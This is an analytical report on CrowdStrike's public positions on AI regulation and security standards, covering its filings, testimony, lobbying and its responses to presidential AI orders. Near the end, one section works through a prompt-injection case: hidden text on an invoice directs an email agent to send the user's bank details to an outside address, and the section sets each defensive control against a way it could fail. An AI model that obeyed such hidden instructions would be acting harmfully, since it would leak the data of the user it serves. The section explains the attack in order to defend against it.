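# CrowdStrike's public policy positions on AI security and regulation

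## Who speaks for CrowdStrike on AI policy, and in what settings?

CrowdStrike is a US cybersecurity company, founded in 2011, that sells software and services that detect and stop intrusions into computer systems. Its original main product is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches laptops, servers and other devices for signs of an attack and helps stop it. The company later added protection for cloud services, login accounts and data, and now sells these together on a platform called Falcon. Its staff also track hacking groups, hunt for intruders on customers' networks and investigate breaches.

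Many of CrowdStrike's customers are governments or businesses that governments supervise closely. In *Defense through Offense*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Drew Bagley (2026) listed as customers many components of the federal government, 43 of the 50 states, 8 of the top 10 financial services firms and "all manner of critical infrastructure entities". The figure for the states comes from a CrowdStrike product page and doesn't show how much of each state's network the company protects. Another customer, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, and issues security directives to federal agencies. In earlier testimony, *CISA 2025*, Bagley (2023) said that CrowdStrike supplied CISA with threat intelligence and technology for defending the agency's own networks and those of some other departments.

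Rules on AI affect CrowdStrike first as a user of the technology. Its Falcon product relies on AI to spot attacks and rank software flaws by urgency. By November 2023, the company was also promoting a generative AI product, Charlotte AI. It has since launched AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, such as reading files, calling other software or changing settings. CrowdStrike's agents analyze malicious software and sort vulnerabilities for repair. A rule that limited what agents may do, or how federal agencies may use AI, could therefore restrict the company's products.

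CrowdStrike also sells security for other organizations' AI. In September 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced joint work with Amazon Web Services, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Salesforce to protect AI models, agents and data. It markets a product for what it calls AI detection and response (AIDR), which means monitoring AI systems and agents, finding unapproved AI use and enforcing limits. CrowdStrike has seen with EDR how a government requirement can help a product category. In 2021 President Biden ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt EDR, and two years later Bagley was calling it a "now-baseline" technology. A similar order for AIDR would widen the market for a product CrowdStrike already sells.

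### The policy staff

Bagley is the most prominent of the company's policy staff. He worked on law and technology in the FBI's Office of the General Counsel, then joined CrowdStrike as one of its early employees and built its privacy and public policy programs. *Drew Bagley*, a profile page from Aspen Digital, describes him as the leader of both teams. CrowdStrike's December 12, 2025 comment to the Commerce Department still listed him as vice president and counsel, but by April 2026 he was Chief Privacy and Policy Officer.

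Robert Sheldon and Bagley share the work of testifying and writing articles. In *Evaluating CISA's Federal Civilian Executive Branch Cybersecurity Programs*, Sheldon (2023) gave his title as senior director for public policy and strategy. He and Bagley wrote the company's November 2023 article on President Biden's AI order, and he wrote the June 2026 article on President Trump's latest AI order.

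Elizabeth Guillot, senior manager for public policy, is less visible. She and Bagley are both listed as contacts on AI comments from February 2024 onward. CrowdStrike files the comments in its own name, so outsiders cannot tell who drafted which passage.

A fourth member of the team, Erik Peterson, handles relations with Congress. He previously advised CISA's leadership on legislation and worked for the House Homeland Security Committee, according to George Mason University's *Erik Peterson*. Executives outside the policy team, including chief executive George Kurtz and Adam Meyers, also testify, mostly about hacking groups and supply chains.

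### How a comment works

Most of what CrowdStrike has put on record about AI responds to government requests for views. In the United States, these are usually requests for information (RFIs), in which an agency publishes questions and a deadline for written public replies, called comments, before it drafts guidance or rules.

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* is a typical notice. The foundation issued it on February 6, 2025, on behalf of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the White House on technology. Anyone could reply until March 15. Replies were voluntary and limited to one per respondent and 15 pages. The government promised to take them "into consideration" and reserved the right to reuse their contents without attribution.

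A commenter can give officials facts, propose wording and object to an idea before it reaches a draft, but it has no vote, and the notice did not promise a reply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that most organizations follow voluntarily. When it asked how to secure AI agents, it received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). CrowdStrike filed a comment that month. If NIST later adopts a measure that CrowdStrike recommended, that alone is weak evidence of CrowdStrike's influence, because other commenters may have recommended it too.

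Agencies also invite comment on texts they have already drafted, which lets respondents ask for specific changes. CrowdStrike's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) responds to one such draft, from NIST. It opens with a description of the company, answers selected questions under lettered headings, and closes with a second, more promotional description and a list of contacts. Six of its seven footnotes cite CrowdStrike's own articles, graphics or filings, so readers have to look elsewhere for independent support for its technical advice.

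### Testimony, articles and lobbying

A congressional committee sets the subject of testimony and can question the witness. The January 2026 hearing was about offensive cyber operations, and Bagley organized his statement around nine questions, one of which was about AI. Lawmakers can act on testimony by writing statutes, setting agency budgets and overseeing agencies, which NIST cannot do in response to a comment.

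Articles have no official recipient, and the company chooses when to publish them. The November 2023 piece ran first in *SC Magazine*, a cybersecurity trade publication, and the January 2026 policy outlook appeared as StateTech's *Legislative Trends Shaping Cybersecurity for State Governments* (2026). CrowdStrike's *After Executive Order 14409* (2026) came out 15 days after the order it discusses. In it, Sheldon published recommendations that the company had already made to officials in routine dealings, so the public filings cover only part of its advice to government.

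CrowdStrike also uses some of these settings to promote its products. Sheldon's article proposes a program and names two CrowdStrike offerings as ready for it, on a page that also offers a free trial. CrowdStrike's *The AI Executive Order* (2026), a webinar for federal and state agencies, paired an analysis of the order with a demonstration of Falcon.

CrowdStrike also lobbies Congress, and some of its disclosures list AI as an issue. Its in-house report for the first quarter of 2024, reproduced by ProPublica, includes "Artificial Intelligence" among the issues. A year later, CrowdStrike (2025) reported $170,000 of in-house lobbying without mentioning AI. It listed only the House and Senate as bodies contacted, although it filed AI comments with OSTP and NIST in the same quarter. Its report for the last quarter of 2025 put in-house spending at $370,000 and, according to the tracking service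 Legis1, covered "federal cybersecurity and artificial intelligence policy" along with several bills. CrowdStrike also uses outside lobbyists, including FGS Global, for which Congress.wiki counts about $220,000 over three reports on subjects including AI, cybersecurity policy and cybersecurity education. The disclosures do not show how much of the money was spent on AI or what positions the lobbyists took.

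Other contacts are less formal. Since 2023, CrowdStrike has worked with a nonprofit on briefings for congressional staff, and Partnership for Secure America's *CrowdStrike* lists AI among the subjects. In February 2024, CrowdStrike announced that it was a founding member of the consortium around NIST's AI Safety Institute. It also belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, trade groups that do their own lobbying.

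### Three presidential orders

Much of the federal activity on AI in these years followed from three executive orders, which are presidential instructions to agencies.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, directed NIST to write guidelines for safe and secure AI. It also told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their security measures and test results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

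In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14179 made it US policy to sustain the country's "AI dominance" and called for a plan to achieve it. The White House published that plan, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* summarizes the plan's aims as speeding up innovation, building AI infrastructure and leading in international diplomacy and security.

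In Order 14409 (June 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement through which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) includes a clause stating that this does not authorize mandatory licensing. Trump also ordered an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, through which agencies and companies that choose to take part coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

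### The record since July 2023

CrowdStrike's *Public Policy Resource Center* lists the company's comments by month. The table below includes those explicitly about AI and adds testimony and articles that deal with AI. It also includes the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies operate, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, a state regulator. Entries are comments unless marked otherwise.

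| Date | Recipient or outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OSTP | National priorities for AI |
| July 2023 | Australian government | Safe and responsible AI |
| August 2023 | Singapore | Use of personal data in AI systems |
| October 2023 | House Judiciary subcommittee (testimony, Sheldon) | Intellectual property theft, cybersecurity and AI |
| November 2023 | *SC Magazine* (article) | Order 14110 |
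| December 2023 | OMB | Draft memorandum on agencies' use of AI |
| February 2024 | NIST | NIST's tasks under order 14110 |
| May 2024 | Justice Department | Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | California Privacy Protection Agency | Proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and AI |
| March 2025 | NIST | Concept paper on cybersecurity and AI |
| March 2025 | OSTP | AI Action Plan |
| May 2025 | California Privacy Protection Agency | Revised rules, including automated decision-making |
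| June 2025 | European Commission | Apply AI Strategy |
| October 2025 | Canadian government | National AI strategy |
| October 27, 2025 | OSTP | Regulatory reform on AI |
| November 2025 | European Commission | AI and digitalization in energy |
| December 12, 2025 | Commerce Department | American AI Exports Program |
| December 31, 2025 | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Securing agentic AI |
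| January 13, 2026 | House Homeland Security subcommittee (testimony, Bagley) | Offensive cyber operations, with a part on AI |
| January 29, 2026 | *StateTech* (article) | Policy outlook for state governments |
| January 30, 2026 | NIST | Cyber AI Profile |
| February 2026 | UK government | Secure AI infrastructure |
| March 9, 2026 | NIST | Security of AI agents |
| March 2026 | European Union | Omnibus proposal on AI |
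| April 2, 2026 | NIST | Identity and authorization of AI agents |
| June 17, 2026 | CrowdStrike website (article, Sheldon) | Order 14409 |
| August 2026 | Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee | Request for information on AI |
| September 2026 | Australian Joint Select Committee on AI | AI inquiry |
| September 2026 | Canadian government | AI transparency |
| October 2026 | NIST | National Vulnerability Database in the age of AI |

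Of the 25 comments in the table, 12 went to US federal agencies or White House offices, including six to NIST, and ten went abroad. CrowdStrike submitted two AI comments in 2024, ten in 2025, and nine in the first ten months of 2026.

CrowdStrike's full list of comments includes none on AI between May 2024 and February 2025, and only one on any subject. The gap may be due to the July 2024 outage, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world and Congress later called Meyers to testify about it. But the same period included a presidential election and a change of administration, which could also explain the gap.

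Consultations about older security systems have also begun to cover AI. The October 2026 filing concerns the National Vulnerability Database, the government's central store of data on known software flaws. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST asked, among other things, whether current methods of identifying flaws, naming products and scoring severity are good enough for an AI-driven environment.

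## How did CrowdStrike respond to the 2023 AI executive order and its replacement?

CrowdStrike welcomed President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in 2023. Two years later, it supported a Trump administration effort to remove federal rules that hinder AI. Its advice on regulation barely changed over that time. It wanted officials to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology, and to favor broad principles over requirements that prescribe exact measures.

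### The November 2023 article

Bagley and Sheldon gave CrowdStrike's view of the Biden order within weeks, in SC Media's *The Biden EO on AI*. They wrote that the order "strikes a reasonable balance" between caution about risks and room for innovation, and called it an early step in AI policy.

Bagley and Sheldon liked that Biden had made particular agencies the "owners" of many next steps, so that outsiders would know whom to contact and gaps and duplicated work would be less likely. They expected plenty of consultation through calls for comment and advisory panels. They also praised the timetable. Presidential orders often give agencies 30 or 60 days for a task, which they considered difficult to meet "at all, let alone in deliberate fashion". Biden had often allowed 240 days, enough for a public comment period. They also approved of his discouraging agencies from imposing broad bans on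 their own use of generative AI. They argued that a ban would rule out uses nobody can yet foresee, such as one that a talented junior employee might think of a year later.

Most of this praise concerns how agencies would carry out the order. Bagley and Sheldon did not mention Biden's reporting rule for developers of the most powerful models. The order identified those models mainly by the computing power used to train them (more than 10^26 operations), whatever their purpose. The article therefore doesn't show that CrowdStrike supported the rule, and three months later the company argued against regulation of that general kind.

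On cybersecurity, Bagley and Sheldon approved of Biden's reliance on expert agencies such as NIST and CISA and on existing guidance. They described his measures on synthetic audio, images and text as "exploratory in nature rather than rigidly prescriptive". Biden had also told the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector to assess every year how AI might make its systems more vulnerable. Bagley and Sheldon's one request was that these reviews also consider AI's benefits, such as finding hidden threats quickly.

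The SC Media version of Bagley and Sheldon's article lists three documents that the order builds on: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its Secure Software Development Framework, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House statement of nonbinding principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. The version on CrowdStrike's website omits the Blueprint and adds a paragraph promoting Falcon and Charlotte AI. The Blueprint was already missing from that version in July 2024, before the change of administration.

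### Comments to agencies carrying out the order

CrowdStrike again welcomed the order in comments to NIST and the Justice Department. NIST had asked how to evaluate AI capabilities that could cause harm, for instance by helping attackers find software flaws. CrowdStrike's *NIST’s Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the Executive Order* (2024) acknowledged that AI could in some contexts give unsophisticated attackers the capabilities of a nation-state. It argued that new rules "should not stifle innovation" and that officials should not regulate AI "for the sake of the technology rather than its application", but it did not propose a test or benchmark.

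The Justice Department asked for views on AI in the criminal justice system. CrowdStrike's *DOJ’s Assignments Under Sections 7.1(b) of the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommended that the department protect its data with AI-powered security tools, because existing safeguards for criminal justice information were "not sufficient". It did not discuss how police or courts should use AI, and it made no argument about regulation.

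### After the revocation

In March 2025, CrowdStrike submitted a comment on Trump's AI Action Plan, one of 10,068 archived in NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, a news summary of the comments, reports that CrowdStrike promoted using AI to detect attacks, called for strong protection of AI systems and their training data, and said that new regulation should not harm innovation. CrowdStrike had given NIST the same warning about innovation under Biden.

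The White House criticized the Biden order much more strongly than CrowdStrike had. In the Action Plan, which CNAS (2025) reproduces, it wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also told OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold back AI.

CrowdStrike replied to that request in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 27, 2025. It thanked the administration for order 14179 and the Action Plan, "both of which promote innovation", and supported "this deregulation effort". It did not mention the revocation of Biden's 2023 order, so the filing does not show whether the company still thought he had struck a reasonable balance.

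CrowdStrike's support for deregulation had limits. It wrote that "sensible, risk-based regulations for privacy and cybersecurity" could have positive effects in the AI era, and that any new AI rule should encourage strong security, including the security of AI itself. Such measures could reduce breaches, but they would also bring customers to CrowdStrike. In effect, the company was asking for light regulation of the AI it uses to build its products, while also asking the government to encourage the use of security products like its own.

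The company complained of "overlapping and conflicting" cybersecurity requirements from federal agencies, states and sector regulators. It also noted that, without a single federal privacy law, American organizations often treat other jurisdictions' laws as the standard. It did not ask the federal government to override state AI laws, although PYMNTS reports that Uber and JPMorgan Chase did so in their Action Plan comments. In the plan, the White House had said it would withhold AI funding from states with burdensome rules but not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

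In December 2025 the Commerce Department was designing a program to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from hardware to applications. CrowdStrike's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) suggested that security might count as a layer of the package "in its own right" and described AIDR as an emerging category of security tool. If the department adopted that suggestion, exporters would have a reason to include products like CrowdStrike's.

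In the same filing, CrowdStrike made its fullest case against prescriptive requirements. It argued that fixed technical rules may soon be obsolete because AI advances quickly and attackers adapt. It also argued that such rules can lead organizations to focus on meeting narrow criteria and lose sight of whether they are secure. The company preferred a flexible approach in which each organization fits its measures to its own risks.

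These are reasonable concerns, but the company also recommended periodic revisions, which would keep specific rules up to date too. CrowdStrike also does not object to every specific rule. It proposed NIST 800-53, a catalog of hundreds of security and privacy controls, as a baseline, although organizations can choose among these controls according to risk. It has also praised the 2021 EDR order, which names the kind of tool to use. CrowdStrike could answer that a government may be stricter about its own networks than about private companies.

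### The same sentences under two administrations

CrowdStrike's preference for principles predates the Biden order. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2023 comment to OSTP, the company wrote that technology evolves faster than law and policy, so a national AI strategy should focus on "principles rather than prescriptive requirements". It later argued against regulating the technology itself in its February 2024 comment to NIST.

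CrowdStrike then reused both sentences almost word for word, including in its *Consultation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2025), which it sent to the Canadian government four days after its deregulation filing. The table shows where these and two other stock phrases appear.

| Wording | OSTP, July 2023 | NIST, February 2024 | OSTP, October 27, 2025 | Canada, October 31, 2025 | Commerce, December 2025 |
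|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "principles rather than prescriptive requirements" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "for the sake of the technology rather than its application" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "thoughtful analysis of a complex, constantly evolving, policy area" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| has deployed AI at scale "dating back ten years" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

CrowdStrike copied some of its earlier text carelessly. It said it had been using AI for ten years in July 2023, and said the same in October 2025. Its OSTP filing also repeated a stray hyphen in "foster-innovative solutions" from its NIST comment, submitted more than a year and a half earlier.

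The repetition is good evidence that CrowdStrike did not invent its view of regulation to please the Trump administration. It also makes the company's compliments hard to take at face value. CrowdStrike used the phrase "thoughtful analysis" about NIST's request and the Biden order behind it, then about the Action Plan that attacked that order, and then about a Canadian strategy that did not yet exist.

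CrowdStrike changed one phrase depending on its audience. In 2023 and 2024, it credited the agencies with noting AI's benefits "and considerations of risks". It left out the mention of risks when writing to OSTP on October 27, 2025, but included it when writing to Canada. The omission made little difference to the substance, because in each case CrowdStrike wrote in the next sentence that AI creates new threats.

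### The 2011 bank guidance

CrowdStrike gave OSTP one example of a rule that fits AI badly. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a mathematical model is wrong or staff misuse it. The regulators expected banks to document their models, test them independently and keep monitoring them.

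According to CrowdStrike, the guidance covers models that make financial decisions directly affecting individuals, but some banks apply it to every technology that uses AI. A bank that buys security software may then want descriptions of all the algorithms and machine learning models inside it, which CrowdStrike called "burdensome on both parties". The company accepted that banks should demand a high level of security from suppliers. It asked OSTP to review the guidance and to encourage requirements that depend on a model's purpose.

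CrowdStrike did not name a bank or estimate the cost, so the size of the problem is unclear. Its description of the guidance is also narrower than the text. In 2011 the regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. Software that scores files by how likely they are to be malicious arguably meets that definition, so the banks may have read the guidance correctly.

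That helps CrowdStrike's case against rules that apply to a technology regardless of how it is used. But it complicates the company's preference for broad principles, which made up most of the 2011 guidance. A cautious bank that is unsure how far a principle reaches may apply it to everything.

JPMorgan Chase was more satisfied with existing rules than CrowdStrike was. PYMNTS reports that the bank argued in its Action Plan comment that existing banking regulations, including those on model risk, were already well suited to AI. But the two companies have different burdens, because a software vendor like CrowdStrike has to write the descriptions that a bank receives.

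The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin dated April 17, announced that the agency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had replaced the guidance with a new version. The regulators now say that a practice may suit one bank but not another that uses a model for a different purpose. They expect the new guidance to be most useful for models that support a bank's significant business, and most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also say they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it.

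These changes address much of CrowdStrike's complaint. Banks have less reason to demand a full description of every model in a security product, and the regulators now take a model's purpose into account. They also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", so Charlotte AI and CrowdStrike's agents probably fall outside the guidance. The guidance still applies to other AI models, as the consultancy Patomak notes in its summary, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Those models may include the machine learning that Falcon has long used to detect attacks.

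The regulators thus exempted some AI based on its type of technology, which was not the principle CrowdStrike had proposed. The exemption may be temporary, since the regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling, and did not mention CrowdStrike or OSTP's review.

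### Risks that come with a model's capabilities

A policy of regulating only uses misses some dangers that exist before anyone has put a model to use. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is valuable both to a defender who wants to fix them and to a criminal who wants to break in. A rule about uses does little to stop the criminal, who is already breaking the law. The developer can test the model before release and decide who gets it first, but loses that opportunity after publishing the model for anyone to download.

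Trump adopted part of this reasoning in Executive Order 14409. According to the Federal Register text, he told agencies to create a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends on what the model can do, not on what its developer intends it for.

CrowdStrike commended the order, and Sheldon listed "building processes and capacity to review models" among the work that remained. This is consistent with the company's earlier filings because developers submit their models voluntarily. Still, Sheldon's comment suggests that CrowdStrike accepts a model's capabilities as a reason for government scrutiny, a view missing from the company's usual sentence about technology and application.

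CrowdStrike's best reply to the objection is the warning in its October 2025 filing to OSTP that rules not "narrowly tailored to address specific harms" could affect good uses of AI, such as cybersecurity. Defenders need many of the same capabilities as attackers, so a general limit on models that find software flaws would slow down the people who fix those flaws, while criminals and hostile states could ignore it.

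This argument is strong against a broad limit but weaker against a narrow rule for the few most capable models. Trump's voluntary framework lets developers and the government jointly choose trusted partners to get early access, which gives defenders a head start, and a mandatory rule could do the same.

CrowdStrike's June 2026 article does not address what should happen if the developer of a dangerous model declines to take part. The administration has continued to favor cooperation. When it presented an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

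### Deadlines in 2023 and 2026

CrowdStrike's published view on deadlines changed. In 2023, Bagley and Sheldon criticized windows of 30 and 60 days as too short for careful work. In June 2026, Sheldon called the same pace "reasonable" for order 14409. The law firm Hogan Lovells called the order's timelines "aggressive" in *Executive Order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"*.

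Sheldon's reason was the coming "vulnpocalypse", an industry nickname for a flood of AI-discovered software flaws that would overwhelm the teams who review and patch them largely by hand. He also cited CrowdStrike's own figure that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% in 2025. Both are reasons to act quickly, but Sheldon did not explain why agencies could now do careful work in a time that he and Bagley had thought too short.

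Short deadlines are easy to defend for some of the tasks. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance on protecting civilian federal networks, and agencies can improve these later. He gave officials 60 days to design the capability tests and the framework for developers, which is closer to the kind of policymaking for which Bagley and Sheldon had wanted time for public comment.

Sheldon expected officials from several departments and the White House to settle many of the details among themselves, and CrowdStrike had already given its recommendations to government contacts. A short deadline is less of a problem for a company with such access than for groups that rely on a formal comment period.

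## What security standards for AI has CrowdStrike asked NIST to write?

CrowdStrike has sent more AI comments to NIST than to any other body. Its comments to NIST have also been more specific than those to the White House, naming individual security controls and sometimes proposing exact wording for NIST to publish.

### Early contributions

In February 2024, CrowdStrike became a founding member of the AI Safety Institute consortium, a forum for public bodies and private organizations to work on standards for trustworthy AI. In CrowdStrike's announcement, Bagley said the company intended to help organizations "embrace privacy-by-design and responsible AI technology". He did not name a standard that CrowdStrike wanted, so the membership shows that the company had access to NIST but not which standards it favored.

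A year later, NIST published a concept paper on cybersecurity and AI and, in *Share Your Thoughts*, asked for comments by March 14, 2025. CrowdStrike replied that AI was not a new concept in cybersecurity, according to its June 2025 comment, *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1 Draft*. In the June comment, CrowdStrike also supported NIST's plan for a "Cyber AI Profile" and asked the agency to make its AI documents consistent with one another.

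Most of the June comment concerned the Privacy Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to managing privacy risk. CrowdStrike objected that NIST had covered the cybersecurity risks of AI but not the use of AI to protect personal data from attackers. It also wanted NIST to add that organizations monitor their devices "using Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) commensurate with risk". This addition would have named CrowdStrike's original product category in the framework, although "commensurate with risk" would have left organizations some choice.

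### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST released a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, started from NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which lists 106 outcomes that a security program should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of software. They considered how AI affects each outcome in three focus areas:

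- **Secure:** protecting an organization's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers
- **Defend:** using AI to improve cybersecurity
- **Thwart:** preparing for attackers who use AI

They then proposed a priority for each outcome in each area. Organizations should usually address outcomes rated 1 (high priority) first and those rated 2 (moderate) next. Outcomes rated 3 (foundational) are less urgent but still important. The software inventory, for example, is rated 2 for Secure and Defend and 3 for Thwart. Megas and colleagues call the ratings subjective and expect organizations to adjust them.

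In its January 30, 2026 reply, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, CrowdStrike asked for a new subsection telling organizations to work on all three areas at the same time. It argued that organizations that secure their AI but don't use AI for defense will miss sophisticated threats, and that using poorly secured AI for defense creates a new weakness.

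The second half of that argument is stronger than the first, because anyone who gives an AI tool access to their security systems needs to protect the tool. But an organization can reasonably secure its chatbots before it buys AI-based defenses, and Megas and colleagues advise organizations to keep checking whether such defenses are mature enough for their needs. CrowdStrike sells these defenses, so it would benefit if NIST told everyone to adopt them at once.

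CrowdStrike also asked NIST to raise seven outcomes to Priority 1:

| Outcome | Where to raise it | What CrowdStrike wanted to add or stress |
|---|---|---|
| Include cybersecurity in the organization's overall risk management (GV.RM-03) | "Across the focus area" | Monitoring AI and finding unapproved AI tools |
| Assign roles and responsibilities (GV.RR-02) | All three areas | Procedures for people to intervene and repair compromised AI |
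| Gather threat intelligence (ID.RA-02) | All three areas | Threat hunting |
| Manage identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) | Not specified | Real-time control of access for people and AI |
| Monitor networks (DE.CM-01) | All three areas | AIDR |
| Monitor staff activity and technology use (DE.CM-03) | All three areas | AIDR |
| Use threat intelligence when analyzing suspicious events (DE.AE-07) | Defend | AI that keeps pace with attackers |

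CrowdStrike suggested seven changes to NIST's ratings of 106 outcomes. None would lower a rating, but so few changes would not make the ratings meaningless. The biggest change was to overall risk management, which NIST had rated 3 in every area. CrowdStrike's explanation for the roles outcome doesn't quite fit, because NIST wanted organizations to decide who is accountable for an AI system's actions, while CrowdStrike wrote about "risk response procedures" for when the system goes wrong.

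Threat hunting means searching a network for intruders that automatic alerts have missed. CrowdStrike, which sells threat hunting as a service, argued that intelligence about attackers is not enough, and that an organization must also collect detailed data from its systems and look for intruders. This is sound advice for organizations with the staff or money to follow it.

CrowdStrike was more cautious about AI "bills of materials", which list an AI system's components. Megas and colleagues had suggested using them to make those components more transparent, but CrowdStrike wanted NIST or CISA to develop the idea further before recommending it broadly. Until then, it said, organizations should evaluate outside models, check where training data came from and monitor their suppliers' AI services.

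Buyers cannot easily compare bills of materials that every supplier writes differently, which is a practical reason to wait. But CrowdStrike did not apply the same test to AIDR, which it called an "emerging security category" and wanted NIST to recommend "throughout the controls". Its commercial interests also differ, because it could sell AIDR but might have to write bills of materials as a supplier of AI software.

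CrowdStrike also argued that AIDR gives a better view of AI use than a "static inventory". A tool that continuously scans for AI will find uses that an annual survey misses, especially when suppliers add AI features to existing software. An organization still needs a list of what it has approved to identify which of the tool's discoveries are a problem.

### Securing agents

In January 2026, NIST asked how to secure AI agents. CrowdStrike's answer, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), focused on agents that employees connect to online business software without central oversight. The security team may not know that these agents exist, what they can access or how they behave. CrowdStrike calls the use of AI without an organization's approval or knowledge "shadow AI".

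CrowdStrike recommended that organizations map each AI agent to the person who created it, detect unusual behavior and enforce limits on what agents may do. Mapping agents to their creators gives investigators someone to ask when an agent misbehaves, but it does not always identify who gave the agent a particular instruction, because one employee may build an agent that a whole department uses. NIST later recommended tying an agent's identity to the user or system operating it, which works better for shared agents.

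On April 2, CrowdStrike commented on a NIST concept paper about agent identity. In the paper, NIST asked, among other things, what information should identify an agent, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to issue and cancel an agent's keys. CrowdStrike recommended permissions that change in real time. An agent would get access to a system when needed and lose it when the task ends or the risk rises. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, but it requires a good measure of risk, because a false alarm could stop an agent halfway through legitimate work.

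CrowdStrike supported building on existing standards, including OAuth and SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), which many organizations already use. OAuth lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. SCIM lets an organization create, update and remove accounts across many systems.

CrowdStrike's most useful criticism was that NIST had considered only one person working with one agent. It asked for plans and diagrams covering agents that work on a task for a long time, agents that assign themselves work indefinitely, and agents that call other agents. The last case is hard because the second agent has to identify the person whose authority it is acting on, and should not gain more access than that person allowed.

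CrowdStrike took these categories from a post by SGNL, a company it had agreed to buy. It had announced the deal as a way to grant and revoke access continuously "based on real-time risk", and it then recommended the same approach to NIST. It did not mention the purchase in its comment.

### An agent reads a malicious document

CrowdStrike's April comment also lists controls against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them. The following example shows how the controls would work together.

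An employee has an agent that can read files, search a mailbox and send email. The employee asks it to summarize an invoice. An attacker has used white text on the invoice's white background to tell the agent to find bank details in the mailbox and email them to an outside address.

| Step | Recommended control | How the attack could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The employee sets up the agent | Discover the agent and map it to its creator | The agent uses the employee's login, so its actions look like the employee's |
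| The invoice arrives | Accept files only from trusted sources and filter their contents | The attacker has taken over a trusted supplier's account, and the filter misses the hidden text |
| The agent reads the hidden text | Detect and block prompt injection | The wording is unlike known attacks |
| The agent searches the mailbox | Give the agent as little access to sensitive data as possible | The agent needs the mailbox for its normal work |
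| The agent prepares the email | Separate permission to read from permission to send, and ask the employee to confirm | The employee clicks "allow" without looking |
| The agent sends the email | Detect the unusual behavior and revoke access | The bank details have already gone |

Limits on access and sending are especially valuable because they can work even when nobody recognizes the hidden text as an attack. Detection is less dependable. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two research organizations cited, in comments to NIST, attacks that adapt to such defenses and get past them more than 90% of the time.

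CrowdStrike did not rank its controls and presented them all as parts of an "AIDR program", but some don't require an AIDR product. For example, an organization can train its staff or deny an agent permission to send email without buying anything new.

### Human judgment in the training data

NIST had asked how to link an agent's identity to a person's to support "human-in-the-loop" authorization. The term usually means that a person can approve or stop what an AI system does. CrowdStrike wrote that this "may be an appropriate control to maintain" for certain uses, and proposed also applying the idea to training, by teaching agents with data that reflects human judgment. It said its own security agents had learned from every decision its managed security team made over ten years in sorting, escalating and resolving incidents.

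Such training probably improves an agent, but it only affects what the agent tends to do, so it can't replace a person who can step in to prevent a particular mistake. In the invoice example, an agent trained on analysts' excellent decisions might still follow an instruction unlike anything in its training data. It could also repeat the analysts' errors, and nobody would have approved the email.

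CrowdStrike still recommended that users confirm high-risk actions, and it said that its analysts keep control of final decisions in incident response. But if NIST accepted the wider meaning of "human-in-the-loop", a vendor could use the term for a product that nobody could stop.

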